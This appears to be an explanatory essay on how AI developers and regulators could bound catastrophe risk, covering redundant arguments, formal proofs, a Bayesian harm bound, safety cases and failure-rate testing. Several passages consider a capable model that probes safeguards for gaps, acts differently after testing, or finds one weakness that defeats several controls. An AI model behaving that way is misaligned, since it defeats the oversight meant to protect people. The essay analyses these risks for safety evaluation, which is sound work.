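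A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. In the example, two independent arguments that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed would reduce the overall risk to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If 1% of the flaws in one also undermined the other, the risk would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, still far lower than with one argument. But evaluators would need a basis for the 1%, as engineers do when they estimate the rate of common-cause failures.

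### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system will have only acceptable effects. The proof can also be about probability, showing for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is at most 10⁻⁸. Other people can check the proof without trusting the AI or waiting for it to fail.

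A safety proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about threats such as engineered viruses. Defenders can answer that a model can be deliberately cautious without predicting everything, and that engineers already prove useful properties of programs and simple controllers. This is a good answer for a system with a narrow job, such as running a power grid through a few permitted commands, but a much weaker one for a system that can talk freely to millions of people, because the model would have to cover how they respond.

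Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to allow for uncertainty about the world. A separate predictor assigns probabilities to many theories and updates them as data arrive. Before the AI acts, the predictor multiplies each theory's probability by the chance that the action would cause harm if that theory were true, and selects the theory with the largest product. It uses that theory's chance of harm as a cautious bound and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

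| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| B | 9.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| C | 0.1% | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |

Here the predictor picks theory C and assigns the action a one-in-ten chance of harm, although it gives C a very low probability. It would keep picking C until the data had reduced C's probability to about one in a million.

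Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent data from an unchanging source, this bound will be at least as high as the true chance of harm. They derive a weaker guarantee for data that are not independent. Both results require the true theory to be on the list, and a practical system would have to approximate the calculations. The method could block many useful actions, but a confidently wrong prediction would be a much worse problem. As with a proof, the method's assumptions could still be false.

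### Safety cases

A safety case like Waymo's can combine tests, proofs and expert judgement in one argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

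The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe is the easiest to support with evidence. If the model fails at every step of a dangerous task even when experts help it, developers don't need to estimate how often it would attempt the task. This argument stops working as models become more capable. Developers who rely on control then have to show that their safeguards hold against a model that may be looking for gaps in them, while those who rely on trust have to account for behaviour that changes after testing.

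Critics of safety cases worry that people arguing that a system is safe will overlook evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator can reduce this problem by paying an independent team to attack the case. But nobody has a record of past AI safety cases large enough to show how often they are wrong, so a safety case can't support a figure like 10⁻⁸.

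### Harms that repeat

Rates work well for frequent harms that people can correct, such as bad medical advice, leaked private data or small frauds. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of incidents by multiplying the failure probability by the number of requests. If a model fails eight times in 100,000 test requests and receives a million similar requests a day in use, developers would expect about 80 failures a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 158. After a month, they could have about 2,400 failures to count, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% if the failures are independent. They would still have to define a failure carefully, because broader definitions changed how the models compared in the paper.

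A regulator could limit such a rate, check it in service, and tighten the limit as models improve. Developers can also count events that might lead to an irreversible catastrophe, such as unrequested attacks in simulation or attempts to get around safeguards. A high rate of these events is a good reason not to release a system.

A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety for advanced AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires four separate safeguards to fail, and each fails in at most one attempt in 100. Developers could demonstrate this with about 300 failure-free tests per safeguard, and multiplying the four rates gives a catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per attempt. But this calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently, and a capable system could look for a single weakness that defeats all four.
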